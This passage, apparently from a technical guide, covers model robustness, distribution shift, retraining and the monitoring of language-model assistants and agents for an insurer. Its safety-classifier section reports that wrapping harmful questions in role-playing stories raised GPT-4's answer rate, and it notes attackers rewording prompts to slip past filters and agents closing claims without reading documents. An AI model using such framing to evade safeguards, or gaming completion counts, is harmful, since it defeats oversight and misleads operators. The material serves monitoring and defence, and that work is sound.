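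This can reverse the ranking of two models. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but by the baseline above, the first has an effective robustness of about 4 points and the second about −4.

High effective robustness isn't enough to make a model useful. Taori and colleagues tested some models trained to resist adversarial changes to images. On one set of video frames, these models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the versions built on a common type of network were 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that an intervention causes.

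In tests of 204 models, few measures improved robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this didn't always work. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

More data of the same kind doesn't help with this. Miller and colleagues found that larger training sets and longer training moved models along the line, but not above it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also reports that training set size alone doesn't affect effective robustness. An insurer that retrains on more claims of the same kinds can therefore expect higher accuracy, but under shift that accuracy will probably fall no less than that of other equally accurate models.

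Effective robustness also compares a model with other models, so it doesn't measure safety. Every model trained before the windscreen fraud passes the false bills and loses 4 points. The baseline falls by 4 points too, so each of these models has an effective robustness of zero, the same as it would have without the fraud.

### Where the line breaks

The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data fails badly in some cases. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tumour images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Adding random noise to photographs also weakened the relation. In the bell-curve model, the relation fails when a shift changes the direction or shape of the data and not just its scale.

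*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) shows that the relation can be restored by letting models adjust themselves to the new inputs, without true outcomes. On the tumour images, R² for accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.97. On noisy photographs, when accuracy was estimated from agreement between models, adaptation cut the error of the estimate from 12.0 to 2.3 points. The relation stayed strong even where adaptation lowered accuracy, so adaptation makes accuracy more predictable but not always higher. Because adaptation changes the model, any gain reflects the resilience of the system rather than the robustness of the original model.

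Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the correct label. When they also corrupted labels with a probability of 50% and the models memorised every corrupted label, those more accurate on familiar images were less accurate on shifted ones. The relation was positive without the corrupted labels, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the models had memorised everything.

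In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on familiar cases but lowered it on shifted ones. The insurer has a similar problem if fraudsters withdraw their claims and those claims are recorded as "no fraud found". A model that memorises those records could score higher on the usual test while being less robust. But few insurers would have nearly as many wrong labels as the satellite experiment.

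A strong overall correlation can also hide a negative one within the data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,800 models on chest X-rays from a hospital system that wasn't in the training data. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on these X-rays was 0.86 across all the images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about 77% of them. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest.

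Both correlations can hold at once. Suppose a better model loses 1 point of accuracy on 77% of the images but gains 10 points on the rest. Its overall accuracy still rises by about 1.5 points.

The method searches for the images that make the correlation as low as possible, which could itself produce some reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of models and testing the result on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed hardly any correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. But a correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost, and a value of −0.60 could go with a very small loss.

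*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* explains why researchers may have been too optimistic. Its audit found that most leading test sets for shifted data still show the positive relation, which suggests they lack the changes that would expose a model's misleading shortcuts. Tabular data like the insurer's gives further reasons for caution. Changed relations between inputs and outcomes caused most of the losses in the tabular benchmark described earlier. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) also plots F1 scores alongside accuracy because shifts often come with class imbalance, which accuracy may not reflect.

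### What average accuracy misses

Overall accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each kind of claim, weighted by that kind's share of claims. A kind that is absent from current claims therefore doesn't affect overall accuracy, however badly the model would handle it.

Alarms cannot reveal an adversarial weakness until someone exploits it, because until then it causes no errors. Suppose the model approves every claim under 300 euros because such claims have always been honest. Its accuracy on small claims is perfect until a garage learns to split a false bill for 3,000 euros into eleven small ones.

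Rare but severe errors hardly affect the average either. The insurer's model normally makes 100 errors a day, which cost 5 euros each, or 182,500 euros a year in total. If it also starts to miss one fraud of 5,000 euros every ten days, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, but the yearly cost of errors doubles. With 20 random audits a day, the auditors would find such a case about once every 500 days.

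A model can fail often on a small group of inputs even when its average accuracy is high. In Waterbirds, a standard set of altered photographs, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, so a model can learn to judge the background instead of the bird. Models trained in the ordinary way have high average accuracy, but Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that one was only 57.3% accurate on the worst-affected group. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists similar shortcuts in text and medical data, including rare words and clinical rules of thumb.

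Kumar finds the affected examples by altering each training image slightly and checking whether the trained model's prediction changes. Predictions that follow the shortcut tend to stay the same, while predictions on the exceptions change far more often. Giving the exceptions more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when training used the true groups.

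A separate test for each group helps only if the group has enough cases. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest groups in all but one dataset had two examples, and validation results were much better than the final test results. Luck explains part of this gap, because a model that is right half the time on a group has a 25% chance of getting both examples right. If an engineer tries 20 such models independently, at least one will almost certainly get both right.

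A year without alarms isn't evidence of robustness if conditions stayed the same. It is more informative when the inputs changed a great deal and a reliable test found no rise in the error rate, as with the switch to the phone app. That result is good evidence that the model is robust to the app, but not to a new kind of fraud.

To learn about changes that haven't happened, the insurer has to create them. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an overview for wireless engineers, provides a suitable test. It defines a fixed design as robust if it never performs worse than a set limit in any condition on a stated list. With a limit of 13% errors, the insurer's model passes if the list contains only the phone app, where its error rate is 10%. It fails if the list includes the takeover (14%), the recession (15%) or the windscreen fraud (14%).

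Investigators could write false bills for such a test, and engineers could simulate faults or reweight old claims. But passing an artificial test is weak evidence that a model will withstand natural changes. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, such as noise and blur, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

### Measuring resilience

Resilience concerns what happens after a model has failed, so the useful measures are times and totals. Besides detection delay, the insurer can measure recovery time, which runs from the alarm until performance is back within the tolerance, and accumulated loss, which is the total number of extra errors:

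accumulated loss = sum over days of (claims that day × accuracy lost that day)

Suppose accuracy falls by 3 points. The insurer can detect this from ordinary outcomes after about 31 days, and needs another 10 days to find the cause, retrain the model and release it. The fall therefore lasts about 41 days and causes 0.03 × 1,000 × 41 = 1,230 extra errors.

Most of that loss comes before the alarm. Cutting the recovery time from 10 days to 5 would prevent 150 errors. Auditing 100 random claims a day instead of 20 would shorten the detection delay to about 7 days and prevent about 720.

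The size of a fall in accuracy can be misleading by itself. The currency fault lowers accuracy by 70 points, but if the comparison of inputs reveals it on the first day and engineers repair it that evening, it causes 700 errors, just over half as many as the 3-point fall.

A system can also recover without returning to its old accuracy. After the windscreen fraud, the best model that uses only the old fields is 89% accurate, so the insurer will make 10 extra errors a day for as long as the fraud continues. These errors are worth reporting separately, because faster monitoring can't prevent them.

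Frequent retraining can make a fragile model look robust. Suppose each new model loses 1 point of accuracy a month, as in the earlier cost example, and the insurer retrains monthly. Live accuracy stays flat at 90%. But if outcomes stop arriving and the insurer can't retrain for four months, accuracy drops to 86%. Accuracy had stayed flat because retraining made the system resilient, not because the model was robust.

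The insurer can see the difference by keeping a frozen copy of the first model and scoring every claim with it. After six months, the frozen copy would be at 84% accuracy and the live model at 90%, so retraining would account for 6 points of the live model's accuracy. The copy costs little to run because the insurer doesn't use its scores to make decisions.

### When retraining reduces robustness

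Retraining can restore accuracy on current cases but make the model worse on others. This risk is well documented for fine-tuning, which continues training an existing neural network on new data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer, and averages the results over ten datasets with shifts.

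| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |

A check on familiar data would favour full fine-tuning, although it is 7 points worse after a shift.

For example, suppose a network has already learned the feature x₁ + x₂, and the correct prediction is 2(x₁ + x₂). In the new training data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing keeps the feature and learns to multiply it by 2, which is correct for all inputs.

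Full fine-tuning adjusts the multiplier and the feature together. If the multiplier starts at zero and training proceeds in very small steps, the multiplier ends at 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.60x₁ + x₂. The resulting prediction, 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, fits all the training data but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero. The feature's weight on x₂ never changes because x₂ is zero throughout the training data, which makes the gradient for that weight zero. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove that it also occurs in larger linear networks.

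Their remedy is to fit the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the small example, the multiplier is already 2 when fine-tuning starts, so there is no error left to correct and the feature stays intact. Across the ten datasets, this method scored about 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points higher on shifted data. Stopping training early didn't solve the problem. The disadvantage of full fine-tuning also depended on good initial features and a large shift. With weaker features or a very small shift, it could do better than linear probing on both kinds of data.

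Another remedy is to average the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

w = (1 − a) × w_before + a × w_after, with a between 0 and 1

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) tested averaging the weights of the old and new networks on CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. Averaging improved accuracy under shift by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, while keeping or improving accuracy on the target data. Averaging generally works only if the new network's training started from the old network's weights. An insurer that trains each model from scratch can't average the weights in this way, because the weights of the two models don't correspond.

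Newer work finds a similar conflict when engineers retrain a model to correct its shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on increasing numbers of examples with misleading clues. The models got better at such examples, even when the clues were ones they hadn't seen in training, but worse at ordinary examples. The conflict may be avoidable, since the 2026 reproducibility study reports gains for small groups without a loss for the majority. But an insurer that retrains a model to catch windscreen fraud should also test it on all other claims.

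### Retrained fraud detectors that still declined

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), a study of fraud detection, retraining helped but didn't stop the decline. The study used about 590,000 card transactions, apparently the same fraud data that Dasari left out of the comparison of retraining policies. The first 60% were used for training, and the rest formed four test periods of equal size. The detector was an isolation forest, which learns without fraud labels. It splits the data at random and flags transactions that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

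Ozechi left one model unchanged and trained four more, each on one of the test periods. The table gives F1 scores for the unchanged model and the best of the retrained ones.

| | First test period | Last test period |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Best retrained model | 0.30 | 0.22 |

This is the same two-by-two comparison as before. If the unchanged model had simply become outdated, the advantage of retraining should have grown over time, but it was 0.03 in the first period and 0.02 in the last. The best retrained model was trained on data from the third period, so its result for the first period also depended on data an operator wouldn't yet have had.

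Ozechi attributes the decline to shifted inputs, but unfamiliarity with those inputs can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on them declined too. The fraud rate also fell, from 4.32% in the first test period to 3.75% in the last, and F1 tends to fall with it. If the unchanged model caught 27% of frauds in the first period and 27% of its flags were right, the lower fraud rate alone would reduce F1 only from 0.27 to about 0.255, leaving most of the drop unexplained.

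The task doesn't seem to have become harder for every model either. A random forest trained with fraud labels showed no significant drop on the same four periods, though Ozechi measured it by AUROC rather than F1. More likely, later frauds stood out less from ordinary transactions, which would hurt a detector that looks only for unusual cases. Retraining that detector wouldn't fix the problem, so its operator would need a different kind of model.

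Ozechi's tests also found no change in the relation between inputs and fraud. One test checked whether the fraud label helped a classifier tell old transactions from new ones. Only 3% to 4% of transactions were fraudulent, so the label could hardly improve the classifier's overall accuracy, and the test could easily have missed a change. The study covers one dataset and one kind of detector.

Its main subject is whether explanations still apply after retraining. Ozechi took the five inputs that an explanation ranked highest, replaced them with typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. In newer models, replacing the inputs chosen by the unchanged model's explanations changed the score only 72% to 77% as much as replacing those chosen by the newer models' own explanations. If the insurer tells customers why the model flagged their claims, it should regenerate those explanations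 after every retraining.

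## Monitoring language models and agents

Suppose the insurer adds an assistant built on a language model that it rents from an outside provider. The assistant answers customers' questions about their policies and also works as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. For a simple claim, it looks up the policy, asks for missing documents and drafts a decision.

The fraud model has two possible outputs, and 30 days later an outcome shows whether it was right. Customers can ask the assistant anything, and many different replies may be acceptable, so someone has to judge each one. An agent may recover from an early mistake, or the mistake may cause every later step to fail. The provider can also change the model while customers keep asking the same questions, and comparing inputs would not reveal the change.

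*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of a language model's output in production, beyond counting software errors and measuring response times. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing a sequence of scores for a change, much as CUSUM does with errors. But no single score suits every use, and each of the obvious ones can fail.

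### Fixed test prompts

The insurer can send the assistant the same questions every week and mark the replies against an agreed answer key. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) test for a loss of accuracy with a one-sided form of the McNemar test described earlier. It counts only the "flips", the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

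For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, their formula gives the number of prompts as

N = p × ((1.645 + 0.842)/δ)²

where δ is the loss of accuracy and p is the share of answers that flip. For a fall from 90% to 87%, δ is 0.03.

| Answers that flip | Got worse | Got better | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 340 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 690 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,370 |

With different prompts in each round, the insurer would need about 1,400 per round.

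If the insurer adds nine easy prompts for every one in the 690-prompt set, and the assistant always gets the easy ones right, its accuracy on the enlarged set is 99%. The same deterioration lowers this only to 98.7%. Detecting it takes all 6,900 prompts, although the 6,210 easy ones contribute nothing. A random sample of 690 would reveal the loss only about 20% of the time. Prompt sets move towards this state, called saturation, as models improve.

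Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing prompts whose answers are unlikely to flip between right and wrong. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 that it always got right or wrong. After these were removed, the remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two ways of compressing the model. However, the reduced set can't estimate accuracy on ordinary questions, and a different model may fail on questions that this one always got right.

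In one test, rerunning an unchanged model with identical settings flipped 1.3% of its scores, because tiny rounding differences can alter a reply. Running it on other hardware or software raised this to 2.4–2.8%. The number of changed answers is also a poor guide to harm, since one compressed version of the model flipped 8.7% of answers with no measurable loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points.

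They also report detecting a loss of only 0.3 points, but the evidence is weaker. Their three tests gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Their rule raises an alarm if any one is below 0.05, which guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%. The evidence for the 0.79-point loss is much stronger (p = 0.00002 on the pooled data), but it took 25,282 questions.

If the test prompts and their answers leak into the next model's training data, that model's score can rise while its work for customers gets worse. The insurer can keep its answer key private and replace some of the prompts every few months. It can then compare versions only on the prompts that both have answered.

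### When the provider changes the model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising 500 prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

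Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the primality test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They argued that neither version could do the task and that only the guess had changed. They also objected that the coding test counted a program as a failure if the model added any text around it, without checking whether the program was correct.

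Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the study. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. In the coding test, the share of programs that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%, but it rose from 52% to 70% when the researchers removed the text around the code.

The two tests used different composites, which may explain why the 84% seems to contradict the claim that the March version was guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes, both greater than 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it got about 70% of the composites right, only slightly more than it could have identified from the last digit alone.

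Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, which further training can change quickly. They found no evidence of lost capability, but they acknowledge that a change in behaviour can break software built on the model. For the insurer, the distinction matters more when choosing a fix than when deciding whether to raise an alert. If the assistant's drafts arrive in a format that the claims system can't read, customers wait just as long as they would if the model had lost the ability to write them.

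Those two versions had dates in their names, so a customer could tell them apart. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes that users might not know about. It uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words) are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model's answer still varies between the two, but even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie.

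When a model is equally likely to give either of two replies to a prompt, three samples will all match a quarter of the time, so one prompt on one day is weak evidence of a change. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over five prompts and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of the 53 services they monitored. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year per service.

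The sample consisted of cheap services, so the rate may differ for other services. The method also detects any change, including a harmless move to new hardware. An alarm is a good reason to run the fixed prompts that day, but not to replace the model.

### Faults that the evaluations missed

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models:

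- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions.
- Also in late August, new code exposed a hidden compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

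Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and undid the other two changes between 2 and 12 September. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

The sample-size calculation above suggests another reason. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, only five or six of 690 test prompts would have reached the wrong servers, even if the test had used the same servers as customers. The harm was also uneven, which was not visible in the average. A user who had one request misrouted was likely to have later ones misrouted too, and about 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously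 on its live systems.

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the model. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. A bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, a change that had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release.

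None of these changes affected customers who sent requests directly to the model, so test prompts sent that way would not have detected them. The insurer should therefore send its test prompts through its whole assistant, including the instructions and stored conversation, and some should resume an old session. The number of tests also matters, because a set of 200 coding tasks detects a 3-point loss only about 38% of the time if 10% of results flip between pass and fail.

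Both accounts come from the company whose product failed, and in both the company admits that users noticed the problems before its evaluations detected them.

### Signals from live use

Complaints are therefore worth reading, although they are a biased sample, as they were for the fraud model. In both cases, Anthropic also found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

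A second language model can grade every reply, which no team of auditors could do, but the grader may also change. Suppose it passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If 90% of the assistant's replies are good, the grader passes 88.5% of all replies. If an update then makes it stricter, so that it passes 92% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, the pass rate falls to 84.8% although the assistant hasn't changed. The insurer can detect this by having the grader re-mark a stored set of old replies, since a lasting change in those marks can only come from the grader. A few random human audits can also correct the grader's average, using the method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier.

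For an agent, the insurer can count completed tasks, but this count includes claims that the agent closed without reading the documents, and the mistake may surface only when the customer appeals. An agent can also fail to complete a task for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's score on questions that required several searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the March version had put correct answers in a format that the surrounding software couldn't read.

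The steps an agent takes can provide earlier evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent increasingly edited code without researching first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, and fewer steps could also mean that an agent has become more efficient. Still, her audit shows that a customer can monitor an agent's behaviour without access to the model.

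The insurer can also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Applying a test such as maximum mean discrepancy to the embeddings of customers' prompts would show that many people had started asking about storm damage. Like any comparison of inputs, it wouldn't show whether the assistant answers those questions well.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends monitoring the outputs too, including their length and similarity to earlier outputs. Tracking length would have revealed one of the 2023 changes immediately, since GPT-4's average reply to the prime-number question shrank from 638 characters to 4. Length would have been a weaker signal in the coding test, where replies grew by only 20% while the share of usable programs fell by four fifths.

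Signals of this kind can also miss a decline within a single conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) followed 30 conversations of 100 turns with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Most of the accuracy loss came early, while a measure of the replies' consistency fell slowly, from 0.79 to 0.64, and rose between turns 6 and 15. None of the early-warning tests succeeded, partly because accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, before a detector could record enough normal performance for comparison.

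### Stopping an agent's run early

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader's scores to test a single agent run, repeating the test after every step. It can flag a run while the agent is mishandling a customer's claim, whereas a monthly failure rate comes too late to help that customer. A false alarm here means flagging a run that would have succeeded.

Stopping runs that a grader rates as unlikely to succeed can eliminate many successful runs, even if the grader is calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a grader rates 99% of runs at a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% at 50%, and both ratings are accurate. Out of 100,000 runs, the low-rated group would produce 495 successes and the high-rated group 500. A rule that stops every run rated below 1% would stop almost half of the successful runs.

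E-valuator instead computes how much more typical the scores so far are of failing runs than of successful ones:

M = (probability of these scores if the run fails) / (probability of these scores if it succeeds)

In practice, a classifier trained on past runs estimates the chance of success from the scores, and Bayes' rule converts that estimate into M. Suppose 60% of the insurer's past runs succeeded, and after three steps the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success. Then M = (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. If M were exact, it would behave like the gambler's wealth in the betting tests, and an alarm at M = 20 would limit false alarms to 5% however many steps the agent took.

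Because M is only an estimate, E-valuator sets the threshold using a separate group of past runs. It finds the highest M each successful run reached and picks a threshold that few of these values exceed, with a margin for sampling error. At the 5% level, this requires at least 116 successful runs. With half the data reserved for training the classifier, the insurer would need about 390 past runs with known results.

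The researchers tested the method with three agents on six datasets of mathematics and general questions. It kept false alarms below the chosen limit throughout. On questions that required several searches, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. Flagging runs by the grader's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but wrongly flagged 60% of successful ones. A 40% limit is far too loose for most uses, and the graders were weak, with AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70.

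Stopping runs early saved a modest number of tokens. On one set of mathematics problems, E-valuator cut token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as many tokens and left accuracy at 48%. The insurer would do better to pass flagged runs to an employee than to abandon them.

The limit on false alarms holds only while new runs resemble the past ones. If the provider changes the model, the grader changes, or customers bring new kinds of claims, the insurer has to collect new runs and reset the threshold.

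### Safety classifiers

Many services also use a safety classifier, a model that blocks harmful prompts or replies. It gives a yes-or-no answer, so the earlier methods apply, but harmful prompts are rare and the people who write them adapt.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier blocks 90 of the harmful prompts and mistakenly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, 1,089 in total. Attackers then find a wording that halves the number of harmful prompts it blocks. The daily total of blocked prompts falls to 1,044, but chance alone moves it by about 33 from day to day. Auditing 20 random prompts a day would find a harmful prompt that got through about once every three months.

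The operator therefore has to test with attacks of its own, and their wording greatly affects the results. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4. The March version answered 21% of them when asked plainly and 78% when the same questions were set inside a role-playing story. For the June version, the figures were 5% and 31%. These figures reflect the model's own refusals, not the decisions of a separate classifier, but they show that a test with plain wording reveals little about disguised requests. The story was also a popular public attack, so the improvement in June may not extend to new attacks.

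A stricter filter can also block harmless prompts. Between the same two versions, the share of ordinary opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. An operator should therefore track both the harmless prompts that the system refuses and the harmful ones that it lets through.

### Rollback, a new prompt or retraining

Anthropic fixed the six problems described above by undoing changes and repairing software, without retraining a model. This is the natural response when a recent change caused the problem and the earlier version still works.

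A customer can roll back only if the provider still offers the old version. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months, so pinning a version only gives the customer time to test a replacement. If the old model is gone, the insurer can move to another one after testing it with its fixed prompts and a staged release. It will also have to find new near-tied prompts, because those that Chauvin and colleagues found for one model were almost useless for others.

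Changing the prompt is often enough when the model can still do the work but behaves differently. In the long conversations with GPT-4o-mini, replacing the full history with a checked summary prevented the early collapse in accuracy. When the insurer changes its policy terms, it can give the assistant the new document. But a single sentence in a prompt can do measurable harm, as the short-reply instruction in Claude Code did, so a new prompt needs the same tests as a new model.

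Retraining makes sense when the task has changed permanently, changes to instructions or documents don't solve the problem, and the operator has enough checked examples and control over the model's weights. Safety classifiers often meet these conditions. The operator usually owns the classifier, each new attack supplies labelled examples, and no earlier version would detect the new wording. The insurer might fine-tune its rented assistant if it keeps misreading a new kind of repair invoice, but would probably have to repeat the work when the provider retires the underlying model version.
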